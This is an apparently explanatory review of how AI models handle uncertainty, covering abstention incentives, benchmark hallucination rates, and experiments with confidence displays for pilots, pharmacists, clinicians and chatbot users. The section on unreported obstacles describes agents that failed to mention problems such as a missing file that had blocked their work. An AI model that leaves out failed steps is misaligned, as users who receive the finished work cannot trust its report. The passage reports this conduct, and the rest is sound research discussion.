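Models often answer anyway, even though their own leaning contains this much information. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2025 and that *Nature* published in April 2026, blame the way models are tested. Most tests count only right answers, so under Chow's rule it is always worth guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) write in *AA-Omniscience* that training models towards such tests reinforces overconfidence.

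Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A version that guesses scores 70 on average, and a version that declines to answer those questions scores 60. A developer who compares the two on this test will release the version that guesses. If each wrong answer loses a point, that version averages 40 and the other still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to penalise errors explicitly.

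In an earlier experiment that tested the incentive directly, Terven and colleagues trained three open models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and trained others with a reward that penalised mistakes. They then scored all of them with a penalty for mistakes, and the second kind of training did better for every model on both sets of questions. That is hardly surprising, since those models had practised under the rule used to judge them, but it confirms that the incentive can change a model's behaviour. In five of the six cases, however, even the model trained with the penalty scored slightly below 0, so it would have done better by declining every question.

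The incentive to guess is probably only part of the explanation. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues tested answered about 30% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 32% of the answerable ones. Pressure to guess explains the first figure but not the second. The models were also bad at telling the two kinds of question apart.

### Components that favour answering

Nguyen and colleagues studied which parts of a model determine whether it answers. Just before writing its first word, a model scores every word in its vocabulary. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". This margin is positive when answering scores higher. Its sign matched whether the model went on to answer 97.6% of the time.

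The margin is a sum of contributions from many components, so the researchers could look for the ones that mattered. They gave each component a dial that could turn its output down, and adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. Most dials moved in the direction of the pressure. The researchers classed a component as promoting commitment if its dial stayed up despite the downward pressure, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed down despite the upward pressure. These two groups made up about 5% of the components in a typical model.

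The components that promote committing to an answer tend to act earlier than those that promote abstention. Between 60% and 70% of the way through the model, more than twice as many commitment components as abstention components had appeared, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the correction comes late and is too weak. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%, a loss that outweighs the gain for most users.

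When the researchers removed the components that promote commitment, the models answered more often, and switches from declining to answering far outnumbered switches the other way (31.7% against 3.4%). They explain this by saying that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That may be right, but it suggests that the description of a strong accelerator and a weak brake is too simple. The researchers also did not test whether scoring rules like those Kalai criticised produced the pattern.

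The classifier that uses these components raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. Most of the gain came from questions that the models had needlessly declined; the share of these fell from 32% to 13%. The published averages imply that the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer fell only from about 30% to 25%.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can retrain the model to decline, or leave it unchanged and filter its answers. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, which answered from memory. They gave a right answer 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t, and "I don't know" 0, where t is the required confidence. This scoring is Chow's rule on a different scale.

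They retrained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it practises on questions and becomes more likely to give the kinds of replies that score well. They tried four versions of the training and ran each three times, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. For filtering, they used the calibrated true-or-false score described above. They also trained a separate copy of the model, the selector, to judge answers, using 8,000 of the original model's answers marked right or wrong. All the tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the retrained models had not practised on. A model that answered everything correctly would average 0.25.

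| Method | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong among answers | Trivia: score | Second set: answered | Second set: wrong among answers | Second set: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best retrained version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
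| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Decline everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector answered more trivia questions than the calibrated filter and got fewer of its answers wrong, and its advantage held in all three runs. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUC of 85% against 78%. Its three training runs took under two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24. None of the changes to reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain.

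One possible reason is the way the rewards are calculated. In this kind of training, a reply's score matters only relative to the scores of other replies to the same question. If all eight replies are answers, each score includes the same −t, which cancels out when the average is subtracted. The model can still learn which answers are right, but it can learn how serious a mistake is only when at least one reply is "I don't know".

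Training may still be able to teach a model to decline. Terven and colleagues had only one small computer and about 500 practice questions, and other groups report gains with different methods. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini also declined far more often than the older o4-mini.

The results on the second dataset, NQ-Open, are more worrying. The researchers used the selector there without recalibrating it, and at the 85% threshold, where at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, 34% were. Declining every question would have scored better than any of the methods. Some of these errors may come from the automatic grading, which marked an answer wrong if it didn't match a listed one. A human reviewer checked 150 responses from the two datasets and found 40 that the grading had wrongly rejected. Correcting those raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is indistinguishable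 from the 0 it would get by declining every question. Even so, a clinic that calibrates a filter on textbook questions has no assurance that it will work on patients' questions.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the best-known current test of whether models hold back when they lack an answer. The original version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 hard factual questions in six fields, including health and law. Jackson and colleagues gave the models no search tools, and told them to answer only if confident because declining was better than being wrong. A grading model then sorted the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The test has three measures:

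- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions that the model did not get right
- index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The index is Chow's scoring with c = 1, multiplied by 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above 0, which is what a program would score by declining every question.

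The October 2026 revision of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, version 1.1, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier version. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in this table can be calculated from those four.

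| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% | 54 |

Fable's hallucination rate of 70% applies only to the 32% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Subtracting that 22% from the 68% it got right gives the index of 46. Roughly a quarter of the answers Fable gave were wrong.

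Fable gets 9 more questions in 100 right than Gemini but also 17 more wrong, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (c = 4), Gemini would average 39 points per 100 questions and Fable −20.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 67%. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the test, 4%, which is impressive only to the extent that the model also answers a good share of the questions.

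Newer models still guess a lot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. Learning more facts doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the index didn't change. The Fable scores include some answers from another model, because Anthropic's system can redirect messages that trigger its safety checks. This happened on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 across its wider set of evaluations in June.

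Kalai's complaint about scoring has had some effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination 5%. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model that knows 60 answers in 100 earns 11 of the 15 points by declining the rest and 7 by guessing. The company's separate Decision Index includes a multiple-choice exam with an option to decline. Most of the other weight in the Intelligence Index goes to tasks such as coding and scientific work, where developers mainly want the model to finish the job.

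### Questions with no answer, and answers that have expired

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so a model could do well on it and still fail to notice when a question can't be answered. For example, our patient might ask how many days her tablets will last without saying how many she has. *AbstentionBench* and two other tests include such questions, along with questions that rest on false premises or ask about the future. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the findings, writing that even leading models failed to abstain reliably and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning consistently fixed the problem. These tests predate the current models, which may do better.

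Longer reasoning could help if models acted on it. But according to the studies that Xie and colleagues build on, a model may write in its reasoning that information is missing and then give a definite answer anyway. A user who sees only the answer won't see the doubt. This may be easier to fix than missing knowledge, because the reasoning already contains evidence of the problem.

A model can also be confidently wrong because the world has changed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. It marked the replies by hand on criteria that included whether they communicated uncertainty and stayed consistent from day to day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's report, found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several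 also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make such errors, and the charity chose topics where errors matter, such as voter ID and asylum support. The type of error is still informative. A model may assign a high probability to a benefit rate that was correct last year, and may repeat it in ten replies in a row. It can't detect from memory alone that a figure has changed since its training. For questions about rules, prices and entitlements, a developer would do better to treat the subject as a reason for doubt, whatever the confidence score.

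### Obstacles that go unreported

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, can fail to disclose problems they have run into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

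A better confidence signal might not help much here, because the agent has tried to open the file and the error is in its record of the task. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which also suggests that the models could often identify the obstacle but didn't mention it. Someone who receives the finished spreadsheet has no reason to check the figures that should have come from the missing file, just as she would have no reason to check an unhedged answer to a question the system couldn't answer.

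Artificial Analysis found a related weakness when it tested models on questions about code. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to omit key facts. Omitting a fact from an explanation is less serious than concealing a failed step, and the test doesn't show that the two have the same cause. But a developer who checks only whether an agent's statements are true would miss both.

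## What do pilots and clinicians do with displays of a system's confidence?

A developer with a usable confidence estimate still has to choose whether to show it to the person making the decision. In most experiments on this question, professionals, or students doing simplified professional tasks, see a number, label or graph beside the system's advice. In the best-known experiment, pilots in a flight simulator had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft.

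### Pilots with an unreliable icing aid

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The pilot has to know which has stalled, because a wing stall requires pushing the nose down and a tail stall requires roughly the opposite, pulling back. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice, although the tailplane is often out of sight.

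As part of the same project, Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of aid on 27 commercial pilots in 2001. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display recommending what to do. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches to landing, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The simulator shook as a real aircraft would. The aids were right 70% of the time.

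Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with one stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. Right information therefore prevented about 12 stalls per 100 encounters, and wrong information added about 59. That ratio, c in Chow's rule, was about 5, so an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to be worth having. At 70% accuracy, these figures imply that pilots with an aid stalled in roughly 39% of encounters, more often than pilots without one.

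Wrong information did less damage on the status display than on the command display, probably because a status such as "ice on the tail" leaves the pilot to choose an action, and she can first compare the diagnosis with the way the aircraft is handling. A command skips that step. Bragg and colleagues recommend command displays for urgent problems, such as a stall, and status displays when the pilot has more time or a wrong action would be very serious. A stall is urgent, but a wrong action during one would also be very serious, so their advice doesn't settle which display to use.

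### Confidence that changes from case to case

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell which advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a continually updated display of the aid's confidence would help. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw a graph of its current confidence.

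The pilots who saw the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. The display may have reduced stalls by helping pilots decide when to reverse. If the aircraft keeps shaking after a pilot follows the aid's advice, she has to decide whether the advice was wrong or needs more time to work, and low confidence is a reason to suspect the advice.

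The aid's confidence was unusually informative, however. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, report that the advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which means rejecting some good advice but makes sense at those rates. If there are two possible responses, and high and low confidence are equally common, a pilot who always follows the aid is right 57% of the time, while one who does the opposite only when confidence is low is right 82% of the time.

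An aid that chooses between two responses and is right only 25% of the time should recommend the other one, which would make it right 75% of the time. The pilots were correcting a fault that the designer could have fixed in software. The experiment is good evidence that pilots notice and use a confidence display, but it probably overstates how much they would gain from one on a system that already recommends its best guess.

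People can also match their behaviour to a system's confidence and still decide badly. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then stated 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that the image contained a target. These figures were accurate, because targets were present in those shares of the images. With the clearer images, the students reported a target 34%, 52% and 77% of the time, so they appeared very well calibrated.

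It was a poor strategy, though. The published averages imply that when the aid's confidence was 75%, the students were right about 70% of the time and would have been right 75% of the time if they had always reported a target. High confidence also led them to report targets in more of the empty images, 63% at 75% confidence compared with 36% when they had no aid.

The students also responded to the aid's reputation. With the poorer images and 75% confidence, they reported a target 85% of the time if told the aid was highly advanced, and 74% of the time if told it was obsolete. The confidence figures were equally accurate in both groups.

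### Adding an explanation

A display can also show the reasons for the advice, so that a person who sees low confidence can look for the mistake. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this combination on 131 students. In each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers told them these meant 90% and 60%. Every student did half the missions with graphs that explained the aid's calculations, so a careful reader could spot a factor the aid had missed.

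The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did use them, but the labels didn't help them tell good advice from bad. When the aid was only somewhat confident, the students took longer and rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The difference from the icing experiment makes sense because, even at 60%, the aid is more likely to be right than wrong, so a student who can't check its advice should follow it at both levels. This kind of label can help only if it shows people where to check and their checks can catch the errors.

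The explanations made students faster and more likely to accept right advice, with less effort. They didn't make students better at rejecting wrong advice, even when the aid was only somewhat confident and the graphs contained evidence of its mistake. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence displays may be more useful to people who are busy with a second task and have less time to check. Earlier experiments that found a benefit from graded alarms, which distinguish likely from possible dangers, did include a second task.

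Clinicians' results with explanations are mixed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with an AI's advice. Those who also saw explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who didn't. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists who saw explanations raised false alarms on about 23% of the healthy X-rays, compared with about 32% for those who didn't.

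Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found a similar pattern among 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who could inspect the basis of an AI's predictions. They became significantly more confident in their diagnoses, but the change in their accuracy was not significant.

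In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024), physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI whose confidence and explanations varied. They trusted explanations that marked part of the X-ray more than ones that compared it with typical examples, whether or not the AI was correct. The study found no evidence that the AI's confidence level affected how sure the physicians felt or how useful they found the advice. According to RSNA (2024), the radiological society that published the study, the explanations also became less precise when the AI's confidence was low, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the confidence figure.

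### Pharmacists and doctors who see an AI's uncertainty

The clearest recent comparison is *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI that the researchers had set to give wrong advice 21% of the time. The AI showed half of the pharmacists only whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind the AI's identification of the pill.

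| Share of correct decisions | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept a wrong drug. They have little evidence for this, because each pharmacist saw only two such cases. The two accuracy rates, 83.3% and 76.7%, represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

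The table's evidence for the display is stronger when all the wrong drugs are counted together. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty let through 18 of 360 wrong drugs, compared with 34 of 360 for those who didn't. But they also rejected about 86 of 1,140 correctly filled bottles, compared with about 52. The display therefore looks slightly worse on overall accuracy, which counts a dangerous mistake and an unnecessary second check equally.

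Real pharmacies have far fewer errors than the 24% in this experiment. If 1.5% of bottles contained the wrong drug (a rate based on the dispensing errors that Lester and colleagues cite) and pharmacists behaved the same way, the display would cause about 44 extra rejections for each additional wrong drug caught. That could easily be worthwhile for a blood thinner but would be harder to justify for a vitamin, especially in a busy pharmacy where the extra checks take time from other patients.

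The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle, depending on the kind of case, than those who saw only the AI's advice. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a bottle, they took 7.6 seconds instead of 9.3. But they were about seven years younger on average, and with 15 people in each group, that could account for some of the difference in speed.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found the opposite effect on time. They asked 28 clinicians who work on breast cancer to classify ultrasound images with an AI's advice. When the AI showed a confidence level below 90%, the clinicians agreed with it a little less and took about 50% longer than when it showed no confidence level. The clinicians may have been sensibly cautious, or those images may have been harder. They also all saw the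 versions of the display in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The researchers also conclude that high confidence made clinicians rely on the AI too much, because clinicians were 1.5 percentage points less accurate when the AI displayed high confidence than when it displayed no confidence level (p = 0.020). But the paper lists a much larger fall of 8.7 points at low confidence as far from significant (p = 0.675). The estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise on the study's other measures, so the two p-values look swapped. If they are, the study gives no real evidence that high confidence misled clinicians.

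Other researchers measure trust, which is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These changes would be improvements only if the physicians still caught the AI's mistakes, and they could also mean that the physicians had stopped looking for them.

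How people rate a recommendation can also differ from how they act on it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, most of them nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### What a confidence display needs in order to help

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest which conditions matter. The most important is probably that the displayed confidence differs enough between good and bad advice to change what the person should do. It did for the pilots. For pharmacists, moderate doubt was enough, because letting a wrong drug through is much worse than checking a bottle again. Chatbot users rarely see such a figure, since models such as OpenAI's describe uncertainty in words by default.

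The person also needs another way to check the system. The pilots could feel how the aircraft responded, and the pharmacists had a reference image beside the photograph. Spain and Bliss's students had only their memory of an image that had already disappeared. A chatbot user with no expert to ask is often closer to the students' situation.

Our patient usually has more time than a pilot in a stall, but she gets far less feedback. The pilots soon found out whether a response had worked, and they had 28 approaches to learn what high and low confidence meant. But feedback isn't enough on its own, since the students in both laboratory experiments received it after every decision and still made poor use of the confidence information.

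A chatbot could make its advice easier to check by describing the problem, as a status display does. If it tells our patient "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take warfarin" instead of just "Don't take it," she has a specific claim to look for in the leaflet, even if she never sees a confidence figure.

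## What do chatbot users do with hedged answers?

Chatbots mostly express doubt in words, and their users have rarely been trained to judge the system. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of how users respond to hedged answers, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw an answer from an AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One of these groups saw only plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was wrong.

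People gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time when they saw no hedges, 77.6% with impersonal hedges and 74.8% with first-person hedges. For both agreement with the AI and accuracy, only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges.

| Share of final answers that were right | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
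| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

(The columns come from separate statistical models, so the first two don't average exactly to the third.)

First-person hedges cut the share of wrong answers that people followed from 67% to 52%, and people still followed the right ones. The group without AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, it would have to be right about 75% of the time to improve their accuracy if it never hedged, and about 58% of the time if it used first-person hedges.

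The difference between the two wordings is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. In within-group comparisons, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it introduced more than the first-person hedge did (from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4%).

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the groups that saw impersonal hedges or none. They were more likely to attribute the hedges to the AI's limitations (21%, against 7% in the impersonal group). They were also less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid the more effective wording.

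### Caution and discrimination

A hedge can reduce overreliance through general caution, where people follow the system's advice less often whether it is right or wrong, or through discrimination, where the hedge helps them reject wrong advice and keep right advice. A patient who ignores every answer from a chatbot avoids overreliance but gains nothing from the chatbot.

Hedged answers often seem to make users more cautious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was either unaltered or presented in one of three ways: with a fixed disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that left out the answer itself. The three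 altered forms reduced overreliance, but mostly because people followed less advice overall, including good advice.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, discrimination improved even though randomly placed hedges can't show anyone which answers are wrong, probably because people responded to the hedges by checking other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Searching was a good idea because copying the AI would have made them right only half the time, while the group without AI, who nearly always searched, were right 74% of the time.

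With a more accurate AI, the same push towards searching could make people's answers worse. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was right. It would therefore improve their answers on average only if the AI had less than about a 57% chance of being right, or about 70% for the first-person hedge. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that an assistant that is usually right should hedge only when it has low confidence in an answer.

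### What readers infer from a fluent answer

A reader who sees no hedge has to judge the answer from the rest of the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. In its experiments, 301 participants each read an older OpenAI or Google model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from word probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

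The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 75% to 78%. Readers' estimates did not do much better than chance, with an AUC of about 60%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The models therefore left out of their explanations much of what they could have conveyed about their reliability. One possible reason, according to Steyvers and colleagues, is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Another is that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes text that supports it.

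In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model said it was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 54% with long explanations and 57% when readers saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. If a chatbot tells our patient "I'm not sure" and then writes a hundred words about ibuprofen, the patient may take the warning less seriously.

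The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of low-confidence answers that began with "I am not sure". In this subset, readers were better at judging the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because nobody had used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

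Matching the wording did not make the readers' own answers more accurate, though. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The readers relied on their own knowledge and the model's response, so the result probably understates how much a good hedge helps someone who can look elsewhere.

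### What "likely" means to a reader

Many everyday hedges are harder to rank than "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a simulated trivia task to test how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
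| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", although the most likely of several answers can still have less than a 50% chance of being right. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean almost the same thing, but the rates at which people relied on them differed by 16 percentage points. That difference may be due to chance, because the percentages are spaced in steps of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

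Hedging words seem to convey a rough order of confidence but not a probability. That is enough for a reader deciding which of two answers to check first, but not for one who needs, say, 80% confidence before relying on an answer. Kim and colleagues point out that even experts often misread numbers, and people tend to prefer words. A chatbot could give both, as in "fairly sure, about 80%", provided the 80% is calibrated.

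A hedging phrase can also have a very different effect in a full answer. In the medical experiment, people still ended up agreeing with the AI 73% of the time after it said "I'm not sure, but it seems…". The answer also included a paragraph of explanation and a list of links, and people had to answer yes or no.

### Marking the doubtful step or word

A hedge at the top of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more precise marks would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty, and three groups of the same size each saw a different display:

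- a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the claims for and against its conclusion, with a percentage for each
- the text of the answer, with less probable words shaded red

Participants could open links or search Google on the same page.

| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
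| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, by about 6 points whether the answer was right or wrong. They became less cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the marks reassured readers. The shading is also a poor guide to errors because it is based on word probabilities, which depend on wording as well as content.

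The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have used the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. Their accuracy wasn't measurably lower, but they weren't significantly faster.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Better uncertainty estimates might have, because the researchers deliberately used typical ones, which are often too confident when the model is wrong. The answers were also hard to check. One participant who reported verifying them carefully and being very confident in them got only half right.

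A display also had less overreliance to correct than in the 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which drew on the same collection of medical questions. Without hedges, people in this study followed 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the 2023 experiment. People may have become warier of chatbots, or the search box on the page may have reminded them to check.

### Arguments for and against an answer

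Someone who can't check an answer elsewhere has only the chatbot's explanation to go on. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) put high-school graduates in this position by showing them answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, split into five groups of 25, knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

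| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the model's full reasoning helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups. Even the summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

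Compared with the full reasoning, the two-sided explanation made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, as they were here, the more cautious group still does better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. But the difference in wrong answers accepted is only about seven in a hundred, which could easily be chance with groups this small.

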